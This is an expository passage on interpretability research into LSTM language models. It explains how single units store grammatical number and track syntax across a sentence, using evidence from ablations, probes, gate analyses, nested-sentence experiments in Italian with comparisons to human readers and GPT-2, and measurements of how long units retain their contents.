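5. The output gate o opens at the word just before the verb, when the network has to predict the verb's form.

The table below applies this plan to "the boy near the cars greets", with one change to match the real unit's behavior just after the subject. The numbers are illustrative and assume a cell state of 0.20 left over from earlier text.

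| Word read | g | i | f | c | o | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.89 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| near | −0.90 | 0.30 | 0.98 | −1.14 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −1.12 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| cars | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −1.08 | 0.95 | −0.75 |

At "boy", the forget gate removes nearly all of the leftover 0.20 and the unit writes a strongly negative value. At "cars", the candidate is strongly positive because the noun is plural, but the input gate lets only 2% of it through, so c barely changes. The output gate opens at the same word. A language model predicts the next word as soon as it has read the current one, so the unit has to output the number of "boy" while the network is reading "cars".

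For "the boys near the car", the singular unit's input gate would stay almost shut at "boys", and its cell state c would remain near zero. The plural unit, 776, would instead write to its cell state at "boys", also with a negative value.

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates and cell states of both units, averaged over the sentences in each condition. The plots match this plan except at the word right after the subject, where the input gate is lower than at the subject but not shut. This is the 0.30 at "near" in the table.

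They tentatively suggest that a delay is useful because of compound nouns. In "the car keys", the first noun is singular, but the verb has to agree with the second. A unit that had shut its input gate completely after "car" could not update the stored number at "keys". After a simple subject such as "boy", the next word is hardly ever another noun, so leaving the gate partly open does little harm.

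The explanation is plausible, but an LSTM could also handle compounds another way. The input gate at "near" depends on the word "near" itself, so the network could learn weights that open the gate for a second noun and shut it for a preposition. Comparing the gate at "near" with the gate at "keys" would show whether it does.

A partly open gate also helps explain the size of the stored value. Just before the verb, the singular unit's cell state is below −1 if the subject was singular. A single write adds a value between −1 and 1, so one write at the subject could not have taken the cell state below −1 if the forget gate had cleared the old content. Either some negative content survived from before, or the unit wrote again after the subject, as it does at "near" in the table.

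Another unit, number 1150, supplies much of the signal that keeps the forget gate open and the input gate shut.

### From a stored number to a verb form

The output layer scores each word in the vocabulary by multiplying every second-layer hidden state by a weight and summing the results. The singular unit emits a negative value after a singular subject, so its weights to singular verb forms must be negative to raise their scores. If its weight is −1 to "greets" and +1 to "greet", an h of −0.75 adds 0.75 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.75 from the score of "greet". This raises the score of "greets" relative to "greet" by 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "greets" against "greet" by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

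The actual weights fit this account. For both number units, the weights to singular and plural verb forms fall into two separate groups, with the signs that the negative encoding requires. The weights of units 651 and 1300, which Lakretz and colleagues picked arbitrarily for comparison, don't separate this way. The output layer receives values only from the second layer, which may be why both number units are in that layer.

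The number units also affect each other through positive weights from each unit's output to the other's input and forget gates. Since a number unit emits negative values while it carries a number, it pushes the other's gates towards 0. After "boy", for example, the output of unit 988 reduces how much unit 776 writes to its cell when "cars" arrives. This effect depends on h, so it occurs only if the output gate of unit 988 is at least slightly open in the middle of the sentence.

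### Units that follow the latest noun

The network still chose the right verb in short sentences after losing unit 776 or unit 988, so it must have another source of information about number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the subject's number from the units' activity at the subject, then applied it to later words in test sentences, all of which had an attractor. They did this for each of the two number units alone and for all the other units together.

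They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen plural case above a randomly chosen singular one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round. The score stayed high throughout for each number unit's cell state. For the rest of the network, it was fairly high up to the second "the" and fell to about zero around the second noun.

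A score of zero means that the other units clearly encode number, but that of the wrong noun. In "the boy near the cars", a classifier that learned the code for singular at "boy" classifies those units as plural at "cars". This agrees with the below-chance probe results of Giulianelli and colleagues.

The network's code for number changes after the subject, so a classifier trained at the subject could miss number information that some units other than 776 and 988 encode in a different form. A new classifier for each word, trained without those two units, could detect this information.

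Lakretz and colleagues identified ten second-layer units that individually behave like this, which they call short-range number units. Each has output weights that separate singular from plural verbs, and its cell state predicts the subject's number with an AUC above 0.9 while the network reads the subject. Each unit's score falls to zero once an attractor appears. Ablating all ten, with or without units 776 and 988, significantly reduced accuracy on the easy sentences compared with 1,000 ablations of the same number of random units. Lakretz and colleagues don't report the size of the reduction.

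In easy sentences, the short-range units help because the latest noun is the subject. After an attractor, they favour the wrong verb form. Suppose unit 988 still favours "greets" over "greet" by 1.5, and each of the ten short-range units favours "greet" by 0.2 after "cars". The total is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so the network scores "greet" higher even though unit 988 has stored and released the right grammatical number. If the second noun were "car", the total would be +3.5.

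Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two number units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb. They describe this as a qualitative impression and suggest interference from the short-range units as a possible cause. Their accuracy figures fit this suggestion. Adding "kindly" after the attractor lengthens the distance between subject and verb, yet accuracy rose from 87.2% to 91.2% with a singular subject and from 92.0% to 99.2% with a plural one. This would be expected if the short-range units' record of the attractor starts to fade after a word.

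Lu and colleagues provide more direct support. They traced the attractor's influence on the verb and replaced the values along its main route with their averages. Accuracy rose from 74% to 94% with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and from 80% to 92% in the reverse case. Their starting accuracies are lower than those of Lakretz and colleagues, but accuracy clearly rose in both cases. The attractor causes errors by adding a competing signal, and leaves the subject's signal largely intact. The route they blocked doesn't correspond exactly to the ten short-range units, so a proper test would be to ablate only those ten in sentences with attractors. If the explanation is right, accuracy should rise.

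### A default that no noun supplies

Much of the network's preference for singular verbs doesn't come from any particular noun. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) split each c and h in the same network into two parts that add up to the whole. One part comes from a chosen source, such as the subject, and the other from everything else. Both parts pass through the update rules at every word, so they could calculate how much of a verb's score comes from the source.

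The difficult step is dividing the output of a sigmoid or tanh between the terms inside it. For example, if a and b are both 1 in tanh(a + b), adding a first raises the output from 0 to 0.76, and then adding b raises it by only another 0.20. If b comes first, the shares are reversed. Jumelet and colleagues average over all possible orders, which here gives each term 0.48.

One source they considered was the constants b in the formulas for the gates and the candidate, which are the same for every sentence. The table shows how often the network, or the part of its scores from a given source, favoured the correct verb in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets".

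| Subject and second noun | Full network | Subject only | Constants only | Without the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The constants favour singular verbs almost regardless of the subject. Without them, the network loses much of its accuracy on singular subjects but none on plural ones. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts singular verbs by default and plural verbs only if the subject provides evidence for them.

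The sizes of these effects depend on the method. The technique they built on always puts the constants first when it divides up a sigmoid or tanh, which in the example above would assign 0.76 to the constant and 0.20 to the other term. With that rule, accuracy without the constants was 14.3% for a singular subject with a plural attractor, compared with 60.5% in the table. The default appears under both rules, but how much of each decision it accounts for is uncertain.

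Frequency in the training text can't explain the default. The plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common there as the singular forms, because English also uses "greet" after "I" and "you" and in "to greet". Lakretz and colleagues had suggested that the network does better with plural subjects because it falls back on the more frequent verb form. The constants of the output layer do favour plural verbs, as one would expect from their frequency, but those inside the LSTM favour singular ones.

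With a singular default, a singular unit seems to have little to do, and in some conditions the ablation results roughly fit this. Without unit 988, the network lost less than 10 points on the natural sentences and on those where both nouns were singular. The network needs the unit when a plural attractor intervenes, where the default alone would have to outweigh the short-range units.

The singular default can't be the whole explanation. In the pattern with "openly and deliberately", which has no attractor, removing the unit for the subject's number left accuracy at 82.0% for singular subjects and 79.2% for plural ones. If the network had no other information about number and mostly relied on the default, accuracy should have been far lower for plural subjects. The short-range units probably still held some record of the plural subject.

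### How local is the record of number?

Lakretz and colleagues describe the coding of number over long distances as highly local. Lu and colleagues found the same two units without ablating anything, by tracing the subject's influence on the verb through the network. They number the units 125 and 337 within the second layer. The strongest route enters the second layer through the candidate g, stays in the cell states from word to word, and leaves through h just before the verb. This is good evidence that the cell state carries number across the sentence.

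But the strongest route accounts for only part of the influence. In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", it carried about 10% of the total positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones, which is a large share for one of 6,946 possible routes. Lu and colleagues also found that units 776 and 988 are important in sentences where the verb directly follows the subject. Ablation had not shown this, presumably because the short-range units can make up for the loss of either one.

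*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) searched for groups of units instead of testing them one at a time. Its method learns which hidden states to replace, and with what values, to reverse the network's choice of verb. It penalizes each unit used and any change to the network's other predictions. When the method replaced the same hidden states at every word, it reversed 99.3% of the choices, using between three and four units on average.

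The search selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also selected two first-layer units, 79 and 498, in every run. Removing these two one at a time had not revealed their importance.

The learned values agree with the negative encoding. Judging by the plotted examples, the published table lists them by the grammatical number of the original sentence. If so, the search made a singular choice plural by setting unit 776 to −1.00, and a plural choice singular by setting unit 988 to −1.00. It suppressed the units with positive values, 0.52 for unit 776 and 0.19 for unit 988. Zero is therefore close to the "off" value of unit 988 but further from that of unit 776.

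In a second experiment, De Cao and colleagues changed h only once, at the subject. The search then selected neither unit 776 nor unit 988. It selected four first-layer units (79, 93, 498 and 630) in every run, and changing about five units reversed 88.8% of the choices. They suspected that the first-layer units set up a memory that other units, or the cell states, then hold. In the published version, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022) report reversing 91.5% of the choices with 5.7 units.

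The difference between c and h explains this result well. Replacing the h of unit 988 at "boy" leaves its cell state intact, so the unit can still output the right number at "cars". The first-layer units feed the gates and candidates of the second layer, so changing their output can change what units 776 and 988 write to their cell states. A researcher who tested only single-word changes to h would conclude that the number units are not involved in agreement, even though they store the number for the rest of the sentence.

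Grammatical number therefore depends on a few units at each stage, but on more than two overall. First-layer units help write it, units 776 and 988 carry it past other nouns, and the short-range units and the constants also affect the choice of verb.

### Other training runs and other languages

Two studies also tested other networks, since a single network could have developed its number units by accident. Lakretz and colleagues report in a footnote that their main findings held for networks with other random starting weights and training settings, but they give no figures. De Cao and colleagues repeated the single-word search on five newly trained English networks. It reversed 88.7% of the choices with 4.7 units on average, almost the same as in the original network.

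The best evidence on this point comes from Italian. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined 20 networks, 19 of which they had trained from different starting weights. They ranked each network's units by how much damage removing each one did, then removed the top one, the top two and so on. For plural subjects with singular attractors, removing two units lowered average accuracy to chance, and every network reached chance with fewer than four removed.

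Removing more units took accuracy below chance, so the damaged networks mostly chose singular verbs. All 20 networks therefore had a singular default like the one Jumelet and colleagues found in English. Unlike the English network, they did better with singular subjects and plural attractors than with plural subjects and singular attractors. Italian plural verbs don't share their form with the infinitive, as English ones do, so the default may show more clearly in Italian because word frequency counteracts it less.

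In 19 of the 20 networks, the unit that mattered most stored number in the way described above. Its input gate opened at the subject and shut before the attractor, while its forget gate stayed high. But not every network had separate units for singular and plural. In seven of the networks, a single unit held both numbers, with a negative cell state for one and a positive cell state for the other. Unit 815 of the network that Gulordava and colleagues released does this, for example.

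The same study found units that track grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives share with their nouns. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, looked for such units in eight French networks. Each network had between one and five units whose removal badly disrupted agreement, in some constructions by more than 40%. The disruption was much greater for feminine nouns than for masculine ones, which Sukumaran and colleagues take as a sign that masculine is the default and that the networks encode it more diffusely. The evidence for a gender default is weaker in Italian, where removing the gender units never pushed accuracy clearly below chance for either gender.

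Researchers have since looked for similar units in large language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports sets of units that respond consistently to a given kind of agreement and causally support the models' grammatical performance. In English, Russian and Chinese, the sets overlap for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement, and agreement between a pronoun and the word it refers to. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar structures share more of the units for subject-verb agreement.

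## The syntax unit that controls the number units' gates, and nested sentences

Units 776 and 988 can carry a subject's number past other nouns only if their input gates stay shut and their forget gates stay high until the verb. Those gates must therefore receive a signal that the subject's verb has not yet appeared. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units in the English network that supply such a signal and found one, unit 1150, whose stored value tracks the stretch from subject to verb.

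### Finding units that follow sentence structure

The researchers measured structure by syntactic depth, roughly the number of phrases that have begun but not yet ended. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth climbs from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers", then falls to 2 at "are" because the long noun phrase has ended. Depth tends to grow with a word's position, so a probe could predict depth well from position alone. To prevent this, they chose 4,033 words from 1,303 artificial sentences so that every combination of position (7th to 12th word) and depth (3 to 8) was about equally common.

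They then trained a linear regression to predict depth from the hidden states of all units. On held-out sentences it reached an R² of 0.85, accounting for 85% of the variation in depth. Some of this fit may reflect word class rather than sentence structure, since a main verb, for example, usually lowers the depth. They report a control for word frequency but none for word class.

Lakretz and colleagues used the name "syntax units" for the few units whose regression weights were more than three standard deviations from the average. Regression weights can mislead when units are correlated, so the researchers also ablated these units together and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size. In four of five tests with a noun between subject and verb, accuracy fell significantly more than with random groups. In the fifth, "the boys near the car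 greet", the result was borderline (p = 0.052). The paper does not give the size of the drops, and ablating a group can't show which units in it matter.

When they plotted the syntax units' gates and cell states, only unit 1150 had a pattern that was easy to interpret. Its cell state rises from the subject to the main verb, whether the words between them are adverbs or a phrase such as "near the car", and drops abruptly after the verb.

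The most informative plots are those for relative clauses, which contain a verb of their own. In a sentence like "the boy that watches the cars greets the guy", the cell state of unit 1150 stays high until "greets", whereas a unit that switched off at the next verb would do so at "watches". Unit 1150 shows the same pattern even in sentences with two extra nouns and two extra verbs. But Lakretz and colleagues generated these sentences only for the plots and did not measure how often the network chose the right verb in them.

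### The sum inside a number unit's gate

Unit 1150 is in the second layer, like both number units, so its hidden state enters their gates directly at the next word. To measure how strongly it affects each gate, the researchers compared its weight into that gate with the weights from the rest of the layer. They first multiplied each weight by the highest hidden state that the sending unit reached in the "near the car" sentences, because a large weight has little effect if the unit emits almost nothing. The table gives the results for unit 1150 in standard deviations from the average.

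| Receiving unit | Into the forget gate | Into the input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| 988 (singular) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

Among 650 values drawn from a bell curve, the largest would usually be about 3 standard deviations above the mean. A positive signal from unit 1150 pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored values and write nothing new. After the verb, the signal turns negative and has the opposite effect. Lakretz and colleagues call these signals a "remember flag" and an "update flag".

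Suppose the weights from unit 1150 to unit 988 are 4 for the forget gate and −5 for the input gate, and everything else entering those gates adds up to 1 for the forget gate and 0 for the input gate. Each gate is the sigmoid of its total input, so if unit 1150 emits 0.81, the forget gate is σ(1 + 4 × 0.81), or about 0.99.

| Unit 1150 | Its c | Its o | Its h | Forget gate of 988 | Input gate of 988 |
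|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verb, output gate open | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Before the verb, output gate nearly shut | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| After the verb | −0.5 | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Suppose unit 988 has a cell state of −1.10 for the singular subject "boy" when the network reads "cars", which produces a candidate of 0.90. With the gates in the first row, the cell state moves only to −1.07. With those in the second row, it moves to −0.39, so a single plural noun reduces its magnitude by almost two thirds.

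The rising signal may also explain why the number units' input gates are still partly open at the word after the subject. The gates at "near" depend on what unit 1150 emitted at "boy", when its cell state had only begun to rise. This would be a simpler explanation than the network having learned a delay to handle compound nouns.

### A gap between the plots and the weights

The first two rows of the table have the same cell state, so the published plots of unit 1150, which show c, could not distinguish them. The weights, however, act on h. Because h always has the same sign as c, the signal must push the gates in the right direction, but it is strong enough to matter only if the unit's output gate is open from the subject onwards. The paper does not show that it is, since it contains no plot of unit 1150's output gate or hidden state, although the researchers had recorded both for the depth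 experiment.

Indirect evidence suggests that unit 1150's output gate is likely open for most of the dependency. The scaled weights rule out a unit that never emits much, but a unit can reach its highest hidden state at a single word, perhaps just before the verb, and emit almost nothing until then. The depth regression used hidden states and gave unit 1150 one of its highest weights, so the unit's output does vary with structure. But a regression can also give a high weight to a faint signal to amplify it. The number units' gates behave as the account requires, but other units could also cause this. A plot of h would show whether the output gate stays open.

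Unit 1150 supplies only one of the 650 terms in each gate's recurrent sum. Random terms of both signs partly cancel, and the other 649 would typically add up to about 25 times the size of one term, which is more than any score in the first table. Most units emit less than their maximum at any given word, so unit 1150 could still dominate at full strength, but the scores alone don't establish this. If unit 1150 alone kept the gates in position, removing it should have let "cars" overwrite "boy", but only units 776 and 988 stood out when units were ablated one at a time. It is therefore safer to describe unit 1150 as the largest known contributor to the control of these gates than as their controller.

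A direct test would be to set the hidden state of unit 1150 to zero between subject and verb, leave its cell state unchanged, and check whether the input gate of unit 988 opens at "cars". Lakretz and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Two subjects waiting at once

Because the network has so few long-range units, it should do worse on the inner verb of a nested sentence than on the outer verb, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. Lakretz and colleagues derived this prediction and tested it in the Italian study. In their example, "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the long-range units already store the number of "son" when "girl" arrives, and the short-range units switch to the number of "fathers" soon after. This leaves no reliable record of the number of "girl" for predicting "loves".

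The English network has separate units for singular and plural, but the signal from unit 1150 shuts the input gates of both. If the account of that unit is right, the signal that protects the stored number of the first subject, "son", also prevents the plural unit from storing the number of a plural inner subject. Opening the plural unit's gate would not be enough, because the two stored numbers would then conflict at both verbs, with nothing to indicate which subject came first.

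The failure should occur only if the two dependencies overlap and the inner subject is separated from its verb. The researchers varied these two conditions independently, using 4,096 Italian sentences for each of four structures. They chose Italian partly because the Italian network handled nested sentences better than the English one. They did not look for an Italian counterpart to unit 1150 because they lacked suitable materials, but they assumed that one must exist.

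The table describes the errors on the inner verb when the two subjects differ in number.

| Structure | English translation | Network | Italian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Almost none | Few |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Almost none | Few |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | Many, but under half | More than on the outer verb |
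| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Over half | Under half (p = 0.028) |

The network performed above chance on the outer verb of both nested structures. As predicted, it did worst on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, where its error rate was above 50%, so it preferred the wrong form more often than it would have by guessing.

The additional errors when the two subjects differed in number must come from the outer subject, because the noun "fathers" can't account for them on its own. The main analysis used sentences in which that noun was plural, and the noun disagreed with the inner subject equally often whether or not the two subjects matched.

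Plots of unit 815, the most important number unit in this network, suggest how. In successive sentences, its hidden state returns to about zero at "says" and then takes on the number of the second subject. In nested sentences, it carries the number of "son" all the way to the outer verb. The hidden state is what the unit emits, so its output gate can't have been shut in the middle of the sentence. When the network has to predict "loves", the unit is already supporting the form that agrees with "son". If the output gate had stayed shut until the outer verb was due, the cell state could have kept the number of "son" without biasing the prediction of the inner verb.

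### Italian speakers on the same structures

Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people make the same errors. They had 61 psychology students in Milan, all native Italian speakers, each read 540 sentences one word at a time. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number, as in "the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers". The researchers counted an error when a participant failed to report such a violation.

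People missed more violations when the two subjects differed in number, and this effect was larger on the inner verb than on the outer one in both nested structures (p = 0.02 for the short one and 0.008 for the long one). The network showed the same pattern. This result is not obvious, because the outer verb is always further from its subject.

Adding the phrase "next to the fathers" lowered the network's accuracy on the inner verb from above chance to below chance. People also made more errors when the phrase was added, but they stayed slightly above chance, and the effect of mismatched subjects did not grow significantly.

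The comparison has some weaknesses. The network's score depends on which verb form it gives a higher probability before the verb appears, whereas people had to notice a mistake after reading the verb. People who readily accept doubtful sentences miss more violations, so 50% is a less exact benchmark for people than for a network. The participants also had 40 practice sentences in each session and learned after every answer whether it was correct. The network had no practice on the task, and long nested sentences were rare in its training text.

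The shared pattern is also weak evidence that people rely on a few long-range units, because other theories predict it. Dependency locality theory, for example, scores the difficulty of each link between two words by how many nouns and verbs the reader meets along it. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) sets out the theory's rules. Under these rules, "loves" in the example above scores 5, because it has to link back to both "girl" and "son", and "avoids" scores 4. The theory was designed to explain reading difficulty, not agreement errors, but it also predicts that the inner verb is harder.

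Few people can follow "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", though "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" is easy and means almost the same. The Italian study therefore suggests that networks and people may differ in degree, with networks managing one long dependency at a time and people two. The experiment could not test this because it did not include sentences with three.

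### Training on deeper nesting

The network's limit could come from the LSTM design or from its training text, in which long nested dependencies are rare. To separate these causes, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained LSTMs on an artificial language. The language has nouns and verbs that agree in number, filler words that carry no number, and adjustable amounts of nesting and filler. Deep nesting was common in some of the nine training sets, which had a million symbols each.

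Most of the LSTMs handled a single dependency longer than any in training, but none handled deeper nesting reliably. When sentences were nested too deeply, the models tended to get the innermost verbs right. One model trained on a lot of deep nesting also did well on the outermost verb but failed on the verbs in between. Success on the innermost verbs fits short-range units that track the latest noun, and success on the outermost verb fits a long-range unit that keeps track of the first noun.

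Surprisingly, a single unit in that model, unit 23, carried the grammatical number of three nouns at once. Shortly before each verb, its values separated according to whether that verb's subject was singular or plural. Ablating the unit brought accuracy close to or below chance in eight of the ten cases where the subject was singular and the verb was not the innermost one.

A cell state can take many values, so one unit could encode the grammatical number of several subjects. For illustration, if the first subject contributes +1 or −1, the second +0.5 or −0.5 and the third +0.25 or −0.25, the eight possible combinations give eight different totals. The code that unit 23 uses is more complicated, but the example shows that having few number units doesn't necessarily limit a network to storing one number at a time. The networks trained on Wikipedia seem to store one number per unit because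 storing more would seldom help them predict their training text. Training on more nested sentences raised the limit but didn't produce a rule that works at any depth, much as LSTMs trained on nested brackets failed to learn a stack.

### The same sentences in transformers

Transformers have no cell states or gates, so testing them can help show whether the failure depends on the LSTM's mechanism. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019, alongside the English LSTM.

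On short nested sentences, the transformers made almost no errors on the inner verb. With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", all the transformers fell below chance on that verb when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The LSTM fell below chance both in this case and in the reverse case. All the models remained above chance on the outer verb.

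A transformer can therefore fail on the same verb even when no number unit is already in use. This weakens the case that the LSTM makes its errors because it has few long-range units, although the transformers' failure was narrower and may have a different cause. In both failing cases, the outer subject and the nearest noun have the same number and the inner subject has the other, so the errors don't show whether the outer subject or the nearest noun misled the model. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and we can't extend the result to later models.

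The English LSTM also differed somewhat from the Italian one. On short nested sentences, it made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, with an outer-verb error rate above 20% in every combination of singular and plural. Its long-range units evidently carry number across a relative clause less reliably than the plots of unit 1150 might suggest.

### Syntax or a heuristic?

Before anyone had examined the number units, some researchers suspected that LSTMs succeed at agreement through shallow rules, such as making the verb agree with the sentence's first noun. The subject is the first noun in all seven patterns of the original ablation tests, so an LSTM could score well on them with either this rule or a grammatical one.

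Lu and colleagues argue that the network's knowledge is general, because one route through the network carries the subject's influence in every pattern they tried. When they kept only that route active and fixed everything else at its average, the network chose the right verb in 70% of the "near the car" sentences, compared with 87% for the intact network. With everything active except that route, it scored 51%. This is good evidence for a dedicated mechanism, but a mechanism that carries the first noun's number would give the same result on these sentences. Lu and colleagues also suspect that the route matters less over longer distances, where the network might rely on heuristics instead.

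The successive Italian sentences are a better test. In "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the second verb agrees with "friend", which is neither the first noun nor the latest one, and the network almost always got the verb's number right. The plots of unit 1150 also count against a rule that ends at the next verb. Lakretz and colleagues claimed in 2019 that superficial heuristics can't entirely explain agreement in this network, and this evidence supports that claim for the simplest heuristics.

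These networks store one subject, protect it while they process an embedded clause, then release it and start again. This shortcut depends on clause structure and is enough for nearly all the sentences in an encyclopedia, but it works only when no second subject needs the same protection. A recursive mechanism would treat the inner clause in the same way as the outer one, which these networks don't do. The Italian study also concludes that the network does not perform genuinely recursive processing.

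## How long different units hold their contents

Researchers found units 776, 988 and 1150 by looking for agreement and sentence structure, so they could have missed units that hold something else for just as long. Measuring how long each unit holds its contents makes it possible to survey every unit in a network without knowing what each one stores.

### From a forget gate to a memory span

Suppose that a unit's forget gate stays at a constant value f and the unit writes nothing new. The upper update rule then reduces to cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁, and after n steps the unit still has a share fⁿ of what it stored. This share can also be written as an exponential decay:

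fⁿ = e^(n × ln f) = e^(−n/T), where T = −1 / ln f

T is the unit's time constant, the number of steps in which the stored value shrinks to 1/e, or 37%, of its size. The value halves in about 0.69 × T steps.

| Forget gate f | Time constant T | Steps to lose half | Share left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | under 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 693 | 98% |

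When f is close to 1, T is roughly 1 / (1 − f), so a gate at 0.99 gives twice the span of a gate at 0.98.

The formula relies on strong assumptions, which Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) state in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*. The input must be zero after the starting point, and the layer's hidden states must not affect the forget gate or the candidate. When a network reads text, the forget gate takes a new value at every word, and the share of a unit's contents that survives is the product of these values. Mahto and colleagues therefore estimate a unit's span by averaging its forget gate values over a test text and putting the average into the formula.

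Such an average can describe a unit badly. For example, if a forget gate is 0.999 for the first nineteen words of a sentence and 0.01 at the twentieth, its average is 0.95, which gives a time constant of 19 words. Averaging the logarithms of the gate values, which is more suitable because the values are multiplied together, gives 4.3 words. Neither figure shows that the unit keeps 98% of its contents for nineteen words and then loses 99% of the remainder in one step. The forget gate also doesn't show whether other units keep writing the same content back, as could happen with the quotation unit.

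### Timing all the units of one network

Measuring how long earlier text affects a unit's value, regardless of the gates' values, avoids these problems. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) did this for the English network of Gulordava and colleagues in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, using a method they adapted from brain research. They took 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by a comma and "and". The network read the second part once after its real first part and again after each of 30 first parts chosen at random from elsewhere in the novel. Because the second part was always the same, any difference in a unit's value had to come from the text before it.

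Chien and colleagues averaged the size of this difference at each word, fitted a smooth falling curve to it, and defined the unit's span as the time the curve took to fall to half its maximum. They examined the second layer, where 635 of the 650 units gave usable curves. About 70% of these units had spans under 3 words, and about 13%, or roughly 80 units, had spans over 7 words. A few still showed a large difference after more than 20 words of identical text. The researchers found similar spans when they repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences (a correlation of 0.82).

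A character-level LSTM with three layers of 1,024 units had a similar distribution. In its top layer, over 63% of the units had spans under 3 characters and fewer than 15% had spans over 10. The longest span was 50 characters.

A unit with a constant forget gate that lost half the difference in 7 words would have a time constant of about 10. Mahto and colleagues estimated time constants from average forget gates in a different word-level LSTM and found that more than 90% were below 10 steps. Two quite different methods therefore lead to the same conclusion, that only about one unit in ten holds information for long.

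The studies agree less about which layers hold information longer. In both networks that Chien and colleagues studied, the effect of the earlier text lasted longer in the higher layers. Mahto and colleagues removed a word from the input and followed the resulting difference in the cell states. In their standard LSTM trained on newspaper text, the difference lasted longer in the first layer than in the second, but in the same design trained on Wikipedia articles, it lasted longer in the second.

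### Stored spans and emitted spans

Chien and colleagues compared whole layers by their cell states. For single units, they refer sometimes to cell states and sometimes to hidden units, and they report no comparison of the two. Which one they measured could matter a great deal. Suppose the swapped contexts leave a unit with opposite cell states while its output gate is nearly shut, like units A and B in the earlier worked example. Judged by a curve fitted to h, the unit would seem to have forgotten the context at once, but the difference would reappear in h when the gate opened.

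The procedure would also tend to discard such a unit. The researchers excluded 14 units because they either showed no difference before the shared text began or showed a difference that grew when it began. If the measurements used h, some of these units may have already been storing the context and only started to emit it when the shared text began. Timing c and h separately would show how many units store information for longer than they emit it.

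### Why the number units have short spans

The two number units had spans of only about 3 words and ranked 129th of 635, even though they can carry the number of "boy" past "near the cars kindly". This is probably because the text after "and" usually starts a new clause with its own subject. A number unit should clear its old contents when it reads that subject, which would remove the difference between the two readings. The 3-word span would then measure how soon the next subject arrives rather than how long the unit could have held the number of the last one.

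Unit 1150, which follows the stretch from subject to verb, had a span of about 7 words and ranked 64th. So about sixty units hold the effect of earlier text at least as long as unit 1150, the longest-lasting of the three units known from work on agreement. Chien and colleagues point out that the function of almost all the long-span units is unknown. Finding such units is the main advantage of a survey over studying hand-picked units, since tests of agreement would not have identified a unit that tracks, for example, the topic of a sentence or whether it is a question.

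Spans also depend on punctuation. When Chien and colleagues used pairs of consecutive sentences, with a full stop in place of the comma and "and", most units had spans near zero. The Wikipedia test sentences for this network are unrelated to one another. If the training sentences were also unrelated, keeping anything past a full stop would not have helped the network during training.

A unit's span doesn't show what the unit holds, and experiments that change the context to find out are hard to interpret. Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words of the first part instead of replacing them, and most units had similar spans either way. They take this to mean that the units mostly register which words occurred, regardless of order. But shuffling doesn't change which words occurred, so a unit that registered only that should have shown almost no difference from the start. The result could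 equally mean that most units are sensitive to word order or to the last few words. A smaller group, nearly all with long spans, kept the difference longer when the context was replaced than when it was shuffled, and the researchers suggest looking in this group for units that represent syntax.

### Controllers and integrators

Chien and colleagues then tested whether long-span units have more influence on the rest of the layer by counting each unit's unusually strong weights into the input and forget gates of other units. Units with longer spans had more of these weights, but the correlation was only 0.31, so span accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Unit 1150 had the most strong weights, and most of them led to units with medium or long spans.

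Nine units, which the researchers called controllers, were densely connected to one another, and many had medium or long spans. Ten others, which they called integrators, had some of the longest spans, but the pattern of their outgoing weights was close to the layer's average. The team ablated each group and compared the probability the network then gave to the correct next word with the probability it gave after the same number of random units were ablated.

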